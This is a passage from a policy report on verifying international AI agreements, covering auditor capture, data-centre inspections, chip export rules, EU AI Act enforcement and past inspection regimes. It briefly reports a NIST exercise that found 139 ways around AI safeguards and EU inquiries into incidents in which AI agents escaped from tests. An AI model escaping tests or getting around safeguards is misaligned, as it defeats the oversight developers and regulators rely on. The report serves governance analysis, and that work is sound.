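Moving the choice of auditors from developers to the government could replace industry capture with political capture. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, whose leaders serve the president. If CAISI licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), an administration could threaten to revoke the licence of an evaluator that embarrassed a favoured company, or encourage harsh audits of a company it disliked.

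Some evidence suggests that politics can keep an unwelcome evaluation from being published. In October 2024 about 40 researchers tested several AI systems in an exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses CAISI, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter said officials had withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said such studies had also been very difficult to release under President Biden. The sources are anonymous and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive remains uncertain.

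Kalkar and colleagues say a body outside government could designate IVOs, just as a nonprofit accredits American engineering degrees. That would reduce the president's influence, but the industry might gain influence over the new body. A mixed arrangement seems safer, in which one body licenses evaluators, another assigns them to developers, and each must publish its reasons whenever it removes an evaluator. A government or company that wanted a particular result would then have to influence both bodies.

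Governments also need the power to act on what evaluators find. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic has circulated in Congress would allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under that bill, an honest evaluator could find serious weaknesses well below this threshold, and the developer could lawfully ignore them.

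### Whose audit would count abroad?

Domestic auditors could save an international regime years of work, because they would already have trained staff and access to developers. But their audits might not cover what a treaty requires. An auditor under SB 315, for example, checks whether a developer has complied with Illinois law. This wouldn't show another country whether the developer had kept to a treaty limit on training runs, unless the treaty's members agreed to add that check to the audit.

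A foreign government would also need a reason to trust the auditor. Beijing is unlikely to accept a clean report on an American developer from a US-licensed IVO, particularly if the full evidence stayed in the United States. Washington would have the same objection to a Chinese auditor. If the two countries recognised each other's licences, each could license lenient auditors for its own companies. Recognising each other's registry entries has the same weakness.

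Recognition would be easier between governments that already share some rules. The EU's code of practice requires independent external evaluators in many cases, and Illinois will require outside audits, so one team could collect evidence for both. Each authority would still have to decide whether that evidence met its own law, and developers would have to let the evaluators share confidential records across borders.

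Joint testing would not necessarily give every country an equal say. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, in which the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. Kenyan researchers influenced the content of the tests, but this doesn't show that they could have repeated the tests alone.

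Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access the test required never achieved more than partial independence. A smaller country could have the same problem in a treaty body, even if it had a vote on each audit.

An international body could adapt the Gujarat method by approving auditors from several countries, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat a random sample of their checks. The second team should include people from outside the developer's home state. Auditors could also leave sealed copies of their evidence with the body, so that it could investigate a disputed finding without giving every member the developer's secrets.

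The home state could still block repeat checks on national security grounds, and the developer might welcome that. Domestic auditors could do much of the routine work for an international regime, but foreign governments would have little reason to rely on them unless the home state had agreed in advance to allow repeat checks.

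## Data-centre inspections, verification hardware and penalties

An evaluator in a developer's office can test the models there but may never hear of one the developer is training elsewhere. Data-centre inspectors would have a better chance of finding it, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Harack and colleagues favour checking chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. Inspections would be the most demanding form of AI verification, and no treaty yet provides for them.

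### How an inspection would work

The developer first declares its data centres, the number of chips in each and the work they do. A hypothetical site might have 20,000 chips.

Inspectors visit the site, count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. They also have to look for undeclared chips. Satellite images can reveal a large building with an unusual power supply, and Baker and colleagues would add intelligence work, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes.

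Next, the verifier records what the chips compute. Some chips could log their own activity, network taps could copy the data that chips exchange, and power meters could show how hard the chips are working. The verifier adds up the jobs that the developer has declared and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time. If each of the 20,000 chips manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. An error of 5% in this comparison could hide a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for notification.

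The verifier then repeats small parts of the declared jobs to test whether they are genuine. The developer first hands over digital fingerprints of its records, so that it can't alter the records later, and the verifier chooses segments at random. If 1% of the segments are false, repeating 300 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. Both sides have to trust the facility that does this, because the developer won't give a rival a copy of its model and the rival won't accept a result from the developer's own computers.

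Finally, the verifier reports whether the repeated segments matched the records, whether the declared models passed the agreed tests, and whether any chips or computing time remain unexplained.

### What governments would have to build

Governments can't yet carry out most of this. Harack and colleagues estimate that rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their estimate depends on governments designing simple monitoring hardware, installing it in data centres, and creating a "mutually verified" data centre that could run checks on secret material without revealing it.

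Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, such as developers spreading a training run over many small sites and armies using AI for secret work. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years. Their estimate dates from 2025, so the work would last until at least 2030 even if governments had started immediately.

Baker and colleagues divide the possible evidence into six layers. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, and several together would be harder to defeat.

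| Layer | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Some versions are already common | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Nobody has solved how to check a whole workload from the copied data |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Could fit existing chips | Needs a trusted facility to analyse the readings |
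| Whistleblower programmes | Could start with little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Could start with little preparation | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Already in use for other treaties | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The technical layers offer the most detail but are the furthest from ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade them until researchers make substantial progress on problems such as building tamper-proof enclosures and countering code designed to fool a repeat run. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed. Nobody has yet tested the full system against a government determined to defeat it.

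### Who controls the equipment and the site

A chip that logs its own activity normally signs the log with a secret key, which the manufacturer controls or can vouch for. Anyone who obtained the key could forge a log, and a hidden flaw in the chip could make it omit some jobs from the log. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so China would have good reason to distrust logs from these chips. The United States would distrust logs from Chinese chips for the same reason.

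This worry has a precedent. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, and rigged many of the machines so that the two agencies could read the messages. Buying from a company in a neutral country didn't protect the customers.

Rivals could build the monitoring devices together and let each side take apart a random sample. If a tenth of the devices were rigged, dismantling 30 would very probably expose at least one, as long as the engineers could recognise the flaw. Baker and colleagues list recognising such flaws as an unsolved problem, because nobody can yet reliably confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

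The government that hosts the trusted facility controls the inspectors' visas, the electricity and the local police, so it could delay an inconvenient test or secretly enter the building. A neutral host would have less reason to interfere, though a powerful neighbour could put pressure on it. Two facilities in rival countries could each test the same samples. This would cost more, but conflicting results would show that something had gone wrong.

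The treaty also has to specify who may inspect whom. If only the United States and China inspect each other, everyone else has to trust that they haven't agreed to overlook each other's violations. Letting every member demand an inspection anywhere would allow a government to keep sending inspectors to a rival country's best laboratory.

Refusing inspections on security grounds is probably the easiest way to defeat the system. The host government can declare a data centre military and close it to inspectors. A site with 10,000 chips like those in the example could then perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, more than three times the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could count refusal as a violation. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that governments have fewer honest reasons to refuse. But a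 powerful state could insist on an exemption for military sites before signing, which would make its refusal lawful.

### Does technical proof remove discretion?

Supporters of technical verification hope it will reduce inspectors' discretion. Harack and colleagues point out that cryptography already lets strangers verify each other's computers over the internet, and they think a comparable system for AI computing is achievable. A repeated calculation either matches the developer's record or doesn't, so a bribed inspector would have less room to write a favourable report.

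Matches aren't always exact, because the same model can give slightly different answers when it runs twice, even if nobody has cheated. The engineers who design the system would have to decide how large a difference is acceptable, how many segments to repeat and which tests a model must pass. Their decisions would apply to every later inspection.

Verification hardware reduces the discretion of individual inspectors but gives more power to the people who choose the equipment and its settings. A supplier that got a weak setting into the specification could affect thousands of inspections at once, much as a developer could by getting a threshold raised. The supplier's home state could also order it not to disclose a flaw in the equipment.

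This is still probably an improvement, because a specification stays the same for years and engineers from rival countries can study it for mistakes, whereas nobody else hears a private conversation between an inspector and a developer. The advantage disappears if the supplier keeps the design secret or if only one country has the expertise to examine it.

### Chip exports as leverage

The United States already influences who can build a large data centre, because its export rules cover most of the leading AI chips, including many made abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule extending these controls to computing power rented from data centres in other countries. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work.

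National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed used in the example above, 750 chips would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule also affects customers much smaller than the leading developers.

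Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Katten notes that if the data centre won't provide this information, the supplier must assume that the use is prohibited. Chips already installed can also require new permission if the data centre starts serving a restricted company. The American government can therefore learn a lot about foreign data centres without a treaty or its own inspectors.

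The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. About 40 countries already faced this requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five new countries if monthly reports are filed on the products, quantities and destinations. Officials reviewing a licence consider the quality of the country's export controls and how well it cooperates with American enforcement.

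The rule isn't capture of an international regime, because no such regime exists and the rule openly serves American security. But Washington could use the same power to shape a future treaty. It could allow chip sales only to countries that accepted inspectors, which would bring some reluctant governments into the treaty. It could also threaten to withhold chips from a country that asked to inspect an American laboratory.

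The monthly reports could help a verifier count chips, but the American government holds them and could decide which ones to share. The rule may also affect who can supply the trusted facility. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that makers of certain advanced chips now need a licence to ship them unless the American government has approved or authorised the designer, and that designers headquartered in Israel, for example, can't get the simpler "authorized" status. An international body might need American permission to receive chips from an independent designer.

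This leverage works best on countries that want to build data centres but have no chip industry of their own. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, although this doesn't show that American pressure was the reason. China is harder to pressure because it already faces strict controls and makes some AI chips itself. Nobody can use American export rules to make the United States accept inspectors. Under a regime built on chip exports, the easiest countries to check would therefore be those that train few of the most advanced models.

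Verification could also make export controls less sweeping. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could reliably check how a buyer uses its chips, American companies could sell to more countries without undermining the controls' security aims. That gives chip companies a commercial reason to support verification, though mainly of their customers.

### What Brussels can do and what it has done

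The EU has no data-centre inspectorate, but its penalties for AI developers are the strongest now in force. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to correct problems. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that an evaluation can include access to source code and that, in the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

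Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 101*, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million also applies to a developer that gives misleading information or refuses access to its model. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing an evaluation, which makes refusal a poor way to hide a violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently and must hear its side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

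A developer can also end a case by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to competition cases, in which companies promise to change their behaviour and avoid a formal finding that they broke the law. Commitments can fix a problem faster than litigation. But they also let a developer negotiate a mild remedy in private, and other governments would have less to rely on without a formal finding.

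So far, the Commission has publicly confirmed using only the mildest of these powers. Mätzler reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has also set up a tool for whistleblowers. Later requests concerned the incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in early November that more questions had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday. She said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so even a large fine for withholding information wouldn't produce a complete account.

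Unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any case will probably begin with an argument over whether the AI Act applies. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers believe it covers models on the market but not models in testing. A Commission official replied that the law applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources also suggest treating the escapes as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the courts reject both arguments, the EU's penalties won't apply to a developer's most dangerous internal experiments, even when the evidence is clear.

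The AI Office also has few people for this work. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. A large developer could assign more lawyers and engineers to one case than the Office has for all its cases.

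### Pressure from outside

The American government has already shown how it might respond to EU fines on technology companies. When the European Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. He promised new tariffs (South China Morning Post, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*, 2026) and an investigation of European trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). American lawmakers had asked for such an investigation a few days earlier (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026).

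These threats concerned other digital laws, but they could easily extend to the AI Act. European companies sold more than €500 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed the same, an extra tariff of one percentage point on those goods would come to about €5 billion a year, more than eight times the €600 million fine in the example above. Carmakers and farmers, who have nothing to do with AI, would pay much of that and would probably complain to their governments. The developer's home state can therefore threaten far larger economic losses in response to enforcement than the developer could.

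Soares reports that researchers and campaign groups pushed in the other direction, urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". One of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, gives some idea of what to expect. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the Commission has made 20 preliminary findings of violations but fined only three companies: the Chinese retailers AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and Elon Musk's social network X (€120 million). Some cases have run for years. The Commission says its decisions have to survive in court and that it aims to get companies to improve rather than to collect fines.

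The smaller fine for the American company might reflect fear of Washington, but three fines for different offences are far too few to show that. The Google fine also suggests the Commission is willing to punish large American firms. Trump clearly intended his threats to influence enforcement. To show capture, an investigator would also need evidence that the threats repeatedly changed the Commission's decisions, such as internal papers postponing an AI case because of trade talks.

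### Penalties and the veto

The EU can fine an American developer because the developer wants to sell in Europe. An international verifier has no market of its own, so other institutions would have to act on its findings.

The most powerful of these is the UN Security Council, which can order every country to impose sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and no permanent member uses its veto. The UN Charter makes a country abstain from some votes on disputes it is involved in, but not from votes on sanctions. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could veto sanctions against itself or a developer it wanted to protect, however good the evidence was.

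A veto can also end monitoring. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, after the panel had looked into reports that Russia was receiving North Korean weapons. The sanctions remained in force, but the panel stopped work.

Governments could write an AI treaty under which penalties take effect unless all members vote against them. World trade rules work in roughly this way, since members can block a ruling only by consensus. But the United States obstructed the system by refusing to allow new appointments to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can now stall the ruling by appealing to a body with no judges. An AI treaty would therefore need automatic appointments as well as automatic penalties.

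Members could also act separately by fining the developer, closing their markets to it or refusing to sell it chips. No single government could veto this, but only those with large markets or important suppliers could hurt the developer much. These governments might punish rivals on weak evidence. The joint approval that Baker and colleagues suggest would reduce that risk if the developer's home state had no vote, but the leading powers would probably resist such a rule.

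### Evidence that rivals can see

A developer has a motive to interfere with a high-stakes inspection, but such an inspection can also be much harder to interfere with. To hide a training run from a full inspection, the developer would have to defeat the power meters, network taps and repeat tests, and keep its staff from talking.

The strength of an inspection depends less on the number of devices than on whether different, preferably rival, parties control them. Suppose four independent layers each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden run. Together they have a 76% chance. If one supplier makes the equipment for three of them and can disable all three, that leaves only the fourth layer, the staff, and the chance drops back to 30%.

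Rival inspectors may want to find a violation that didn't happen. Each side should therefore keep its own sealed copy of the readings, so that a false accusation would be as easy to expose as a false denial. This works for chip counts and power use, but less well for judgements about whether a model is dangerous, on which honest experts may disagree.

Good evidence is also of little use against a state that can veto the penalty or close a data centre to inspectors on security grounds. For a powerful state, gaining control of the list of exempt sites while diplomats are still drafting the treaty would be safer than deceiving inspectors later, and probably much easier.

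## What happened in regimes that check both states and firms

No international AI regime has run long enough to show whether cheap measures resist capture better than costly enforcement. But governments have checked other industries for decades, and powerful states and firms have often tried to skew the results. Six cases offer some evidence. Two involve intrusive inspection, three involve cheap disclosure or ranking, and one, the private inspection of ships, falls in between.

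### Chemical plants open to inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, covers private factories as well as armies, because many ordinary chemicals can also go into weapons. A substance used in ballpoint ink can also be used to make mustard gas. Companies declare what they make, and OPCW inspectors visit some of the sites. A member that suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection at very short notice, even of an undeclared site.

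The Chemical Weapons Convention requires little of most companies. William Reinsch of the US Commerce Department told senators that about 2,000 American plant sites would have to file declarations, more than 90% of them on a simple three-page form. He expected about 40 routine inspections of commercial sites a year, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of the Senate hearing.

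Inspections intrude on a company but don't cost it much money. In *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, Brock (2000) collected figures from the first seven American companies to host inspectors, which reported costs of $6,000 to $107,000. Nobody audited these figures, and the companies counted different costs, with one including business lost by suspending production.

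Companies worried more about their secrets. At the Senate hearing, a witness from a national laboratory described a mock inspection of a rocket-propellant plant. Samples taken outside the building revealed the propellant's ingredients and a lot about how the plant made it.

The chemical industry helped write the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, traces its role to 1978, when American negotiators invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise them. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide from around 1990, dates the industry's interest to the late 1980s, when a treaty suddenly seemed close. Both accounts could be right if a few advisers took part early and most companies paid attention only later.

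In October 1987 the association endorsed the treaty but opposed expanding the planned checks on whether factories were making weapons, and argued that no routine system could be foolproof. Its president, Frederick Webber, later told senators that the association had helped develop the inspection procedures and tested them repeatedly. In the end, only about 200 American facilities were subject to both reporting and inspection.

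The chemical industry helped to write its own inspection rules, which looks like weak capture at most. Inspectors had good reason to concentrate on the most dangerous chemicals, and a challenge inspection could still reach a plant outside the routine system. The industry's tests also probably made the procedures more practical.

The American government weakened the checks further after the treaty was finished. Bowman (2002) points out in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that U.S. law lets the president refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no such right. American law also forbids sending inspection samples to laboratories abroad. It exempts some unlisted chemicals, by-products and waste from reporting and inspection, partly to help paper manufacturers. Critics told Congress that other countries would copy the right to refuse even if no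 president ever used it.

The inspections went ahead anyway, though the first visit to an American company did not come until May 2000. Companies covered labels on pipes, moved barrels out of sight and kept inspectors under escort. Some summarized their production data because the raw records would have revealed secrets. A dishonest company could use the same methods to hide a violation, but it would also have to get past the inspectors' samples. Brock found that the companies believed they had protected their secrets while satisfying the inspectors, and none reported bad publicity.

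More than 25 years after the treaty came into force, no member had demanded a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred cheating. Governments may also have feared facing a demand in return, or expected a powerful state to refuse.

### A biological inspectorate that never opened

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories and admit international inspectors. The protocol never came into force, so nobody knows what it would have cost companies.

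Biological production is harder to inspect than chemical production. Tucker notes that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a dangerous amount of anthrax within weeks, and that companies use similar equipment to make vaccines, beer and yoghurt. Negotiators therefore couldn't exempt most ordinary factories by setting a limit in tonnes, as they could for many chemicals.

The American drug makers' association, PhRMA, accepted annual declarations, but it wanted inspections only when a country had alleged a violation and three-quarters of a governing council had voted to proceed. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what information was confidential, which would have let the company decide what evidence the inspectors could see.

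The US departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce sided with drug makers in favouring weaker inspections, while National Security Council staff wanted stronger ones. In January 1998 the Clinton administration settled on a compromise that ruled out random visits but accepted visits to clear up errors in a declaration. It also allowed a simple majority to approve a challenge inspection. PhRMA criticised even this compromise, fearing that hostile governments would use the visits for harassment or spying.

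Other governments also tried to limit the inspectors' powers. Russia opposed random visits and wanted complaints to go to the UN Security Council, where it has a veto. China and Pakistan wanted tighter restrictions on access.

In July 2001 President George W. Bush's new administration rejected the protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said his government could not support the text "even with changes". He argued that inspections would endanger companies' secrets and American biodefence programmes but have almost no chance of catching a cheat. According to an official close to the talks, no other country at that session opposed the protocol. Most governments were unwilling to continue without the United States, and they couldn't agree on a report about what had happened.

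It is hard to tell how much of this the drug makers caused. Their demands had helped to weaken the proposed inspections, and the administration then cited the protocol's weakness as a reason to reject it. But the Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence research of their own to protect. According to Dando and Whitby (2025), Mahley said in 2010 that Washington had also been concerned because many people saw the chemical treaty as a model for the protocol.

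The change of president from Clinton to Bush may have mattered more than industry pressure. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy for Clinton's National Security Council, wrote that the Clinton administration would have embraced the protocol. Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, said that Clinton's administration would probably have rejected it too. Both had a reason to favor their own account. If Harris was right, the same industry pressure had not turned the Clinton administration against the protocol.

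### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Tucker's main explanation is trust. American officials consulted chemical companies for years but largely excluded drug makers from the biological talks. PhRMA had no say in the 1998 compromise. The State Department had also mishandled a 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which made the drug industry more wary of international inspections.

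Drug companies also had more to lose from a leak. A maker of bulk chemicals may depend on efficient production and cheap raw materials, while a drug maker's most valuable secret may fit in a test tube. Tucker cites an estimate that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin were worth more than $1 billion.

Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to want the treaty. If the United States stayed out, members would have to restrict trade in certain chemicals with American firms. The White House's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* repeats the industry's estimate that this could put $600 million of sales at risk every year. If all 40 of the expected yearly inspections had cost $107,000, the highest figure in Brock's sample, the total would have been about $4.3 million. Even if only 5% of the threatened sales was profit, companies stood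 to lose $30 million a year outside the treaty. The White House published the estimate to win votes, so it may be too high, and the calculation leaves out the cost of paperwork and leaks. Drug makers, unlike chemical companies, would have lost no sales if the biological protocol had failed.

The trade restrictions seem at least as important as the consultation. According to the same White House document, PhRMA supported the chemical treaty, so it didn't oppose every kind of inspection. It objected when inspectors might enter many of its members' plants and those members would gain little in return.

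AI developers resemble drug makers in that somebody could carry a model's weights out of the building on a few storage devices. But a large data centre, like a large chemical plant, is hard to hide, and a threshold can exclude most small companies. Developers might accept inspectors more readily if membership gave them access to chips and foreign customers.

### Matching payments from oil and mining companies

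Disclosure requires much less of a company. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), launched by Britain in 2002, checks what companies pay governments for oil, gas and minerals. Companies report what they paid, governments report what they received, and an independent administrator compares the figures. In each country, officials, companies and civil society groups oversee the process together.

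This requires some accounting work from companies, and the initiative can do little more to a country than suspend or expel it. The comparison is still useful because two parties with different interests supply the numbers. Nigeria's reports, for example, showed that the state oil company had failed to hand over billions of dollars.

Governments have tried to interfere mainly with the people who could use the figures. Azerbaijan restricted independent groups, and the EITI's board downgraded its membership in 2015. In March 2017 the board suspended Azerbaijan rather than certify a country that was silencing its critics. Azerbaijan then left, and the EITI could no longer check it at all.

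Companies resisted supplying data. ExxonMobil and Chevron declined to publish their American income-tax payments under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). In early 2017, after lobbying by the oil industry, Congress cancelled a separate rule that would have made oil and mining companies disclose payments for each project. That November, the United States stopped taking part as a country under review, saying its laws didn't fit the EITI's requirements, but it continued to support the EITI's checks on other countries.

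Some cross-country studies find that EITI membership limits the growth of corruption in mineral-rich countries, while others find that members do no better than they did before joining, or than similar non-members. Governments that join may already be more willing to reform, which makes either result hard to interpret. The matched figures also don't show whether the original contract was fair, since a company can accurately report a low payment that it secured with a bribe.

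### Diamonds with certificates

The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, is meant to stop rebel armies from paying for wars with rough diamonds. Each shipment must travel in a sealed container with a government certificate, and members may trade rough diamonds only with each other. The paperwork and secure packaging cost companies little compared with the value of the diamonds.

The trade ban gives the certificates some force. In 2004 members expelled the Republic of Congo because it couldn't explain where its large diamond exports came from. After that, the country had little to gain from forging more certificates because nobody would accept them. It tightened its controls and rejoined three years later.

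Events in Zimbabwe exposed a larger weakness in the Kimberley Process, the international scheme for certifying diamonds. In 2008 soldiers took over the Marange diamond fields and killed more than 200 people, according to human rights groups. Members of the scheme restricted exports from Marange the next year but allowed them again in 2011. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped create the scheme, left in protest.

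The Kimberley rules define conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels against legitimate governments, so diamonds that finance violence by a government's own army don't count. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia and several of its allies kept a discussion of Russian diamonds off the agenda. The Russian state was protecting a firm it partly owns, Alrosa, which is one of the world's largest diamond producers.

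This isn't clearly capture, because the founders had agreed on the narrow definition of conflict diamonds. But a state comes close to capture when it repeatedly prevents members from even discussing a gap in the rules. The Group of Seven eventually restricted Russian diamonds without waiting for the Kimberley Process.

Supporters of the Kimberley Process say that conflict diamonds now make up less than 1% of the diamond trade, a figure that relies on the scheme's own definition of a conflict diamond. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended before the scheme began, so its certificates can't explain all of the fall in conflict diamonds.

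### A ranking worth falsifying

Unlike regimes that check both states and firms, the World Bank's annual Doing Business report rated only governments. It scored up to 190 economies on matters such as how long it took to register a company. Most of the information came from local lawyers and accountants who answered questionnaires, so being rated placed almost no burden on governments.

However, governments used a good rank to attract investors, and India and Russia both made a higher rank an official goal. The Bank also sold governments advice on improving their business rules, so it sometimes rated its own clients.

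World Bank staff altered data for the Doing Business rankings after it was collected but before the results were published. According to investigators from a law firm hired by the Bank, China was due to fall to 85th place in the 2018 edition, but staff changed its data and it stayed in 78th. Chinese officials had complained to senior managers about the country's position, and the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase. The investigators also found that staff had changed Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition, which kept it ahead of Jordan as the most improved country.

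The investigators said Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to the Bank's president had put pressure on staff over China. She denied wrongdoing and kept her later job as head of the International Monetary Fund. The Bank dropped the ranking in September 2021.

Nobody showed that China had asked for false data, so the case does not meet the strictest test for capture. It is still a serious warning for anyone designing an AI register, because an office that both holds the data and calculates a valuable result may favour a powerful member without a bribe or even an explicit request.

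### Ships whose owners choose the inspector

Classification societies set technical rules for ships and check whether ships meet them. The oldest, Lloyd's Register, dates from 1760. A ship's owner chooses and pays the society. The flag state, where the ship is registered, often authorises the same society to issue certificates that international treaties require, so a private body can check a private firm on behalf of a government.

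Surveys are much more demanding than a registry entry. Surveyors examine the hull and machinery regularly, and repairs can keep a ship out of service for weeks. Without a valid certificate, an owner will struggle to get insurance, cargo or access to ports.

The weak point is that shipowners choose who verifies their ships. An owner facing an expensive repair can look for a more lenient classification society, and a flag state that earns registration fees may be reluctant to object and risk losing the owner. The owner can also register the ship under another flag. AI developers could similarly look for a more lenient verifier or move to another jurisdiction.

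The system has failed badly at times. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, registered in Malta and certified by the Italian society RINA, broke up off Brittany and spilled thousands of tonnes of oil. French courts later held RINA partly responsible. Three years later the *Prestige*, which had a valid certificate from an American society, caused another huge spill off Spain. Spain sued that society in American courts but failed to win damages. An accident doesn't prove that a surveyor was lenient, but these rulings show that an auditor's liability can depend heavily on where the victims sue.

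Other checks offset some of the owners' influence. Port authorities inspect foreign ships, can detain unsafe ones, and publish detention records by flag and by society. Their inspectors don't depend on the owner for their next contract, much as the assigned auditors in Gujarat didn't depend on the factory. A society whose ships often fail these inspections may lose customers and official recognition. The largest societies have also agreed to pass on a ship's records when its owner changes society, so the owner can't easily avoid an overdue repair by switching.

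### Reading the cases for and against cheap measures

| Regime | Burden on the verified party | Who tried to bend it | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical inspections | Intrusive, though modest in money | Chemical industry; United States | Writing the rules; access for inspectors | Running, with American exemptions |
| Biological protocol | Intrusive; expense unknown | United States, Russia and others; drug makers | Writing the rules | Never came into force |
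| EITI | Low | Azerbaijan; some oil companies | Supplying data; outside criticism | Running, but some countries left |
| Kimberley Process | Low | Zimbabwe; Russia and allies | Scope of the rules; action on abuses | Running, with a narrow definition |
| Doing Business | Almost none | World Bank managers, to the benefit of China and others | Checking data and stating the result | Dropped in 2021 |
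| Classification societies | Moderate to high | Shipowners; some flag states | Choosing the verifier | Running, with port inspections as a second check |

The main argument for undemanding measures is that they last. The EITI and the Kimberley Process have both operated for more than 20 years, while powerful opponents stopped the biological protocol before inspectors made any visits. The chemical treaty did better, but the United States gave itself a right to refuse inspections, which the treaty doesn't provide. A government that wants to get an AI agreement started may reasonably choose to begin with disclosure.

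The regimes compare differently when judged by whether their findings were honest. The clearest case of altered results is Doing Business, the least burdensome measure in the table. Brock's evidence covers only the first few months of American chemical inspections, but it contains no sign that a company distorted an inspector's conclusion. The Kimberley Process has survived partly because its definition of conflict diamonds lets members avoid their hardest disputes. High compliance with its rules doesn't show that they work, because they are easy to follow.

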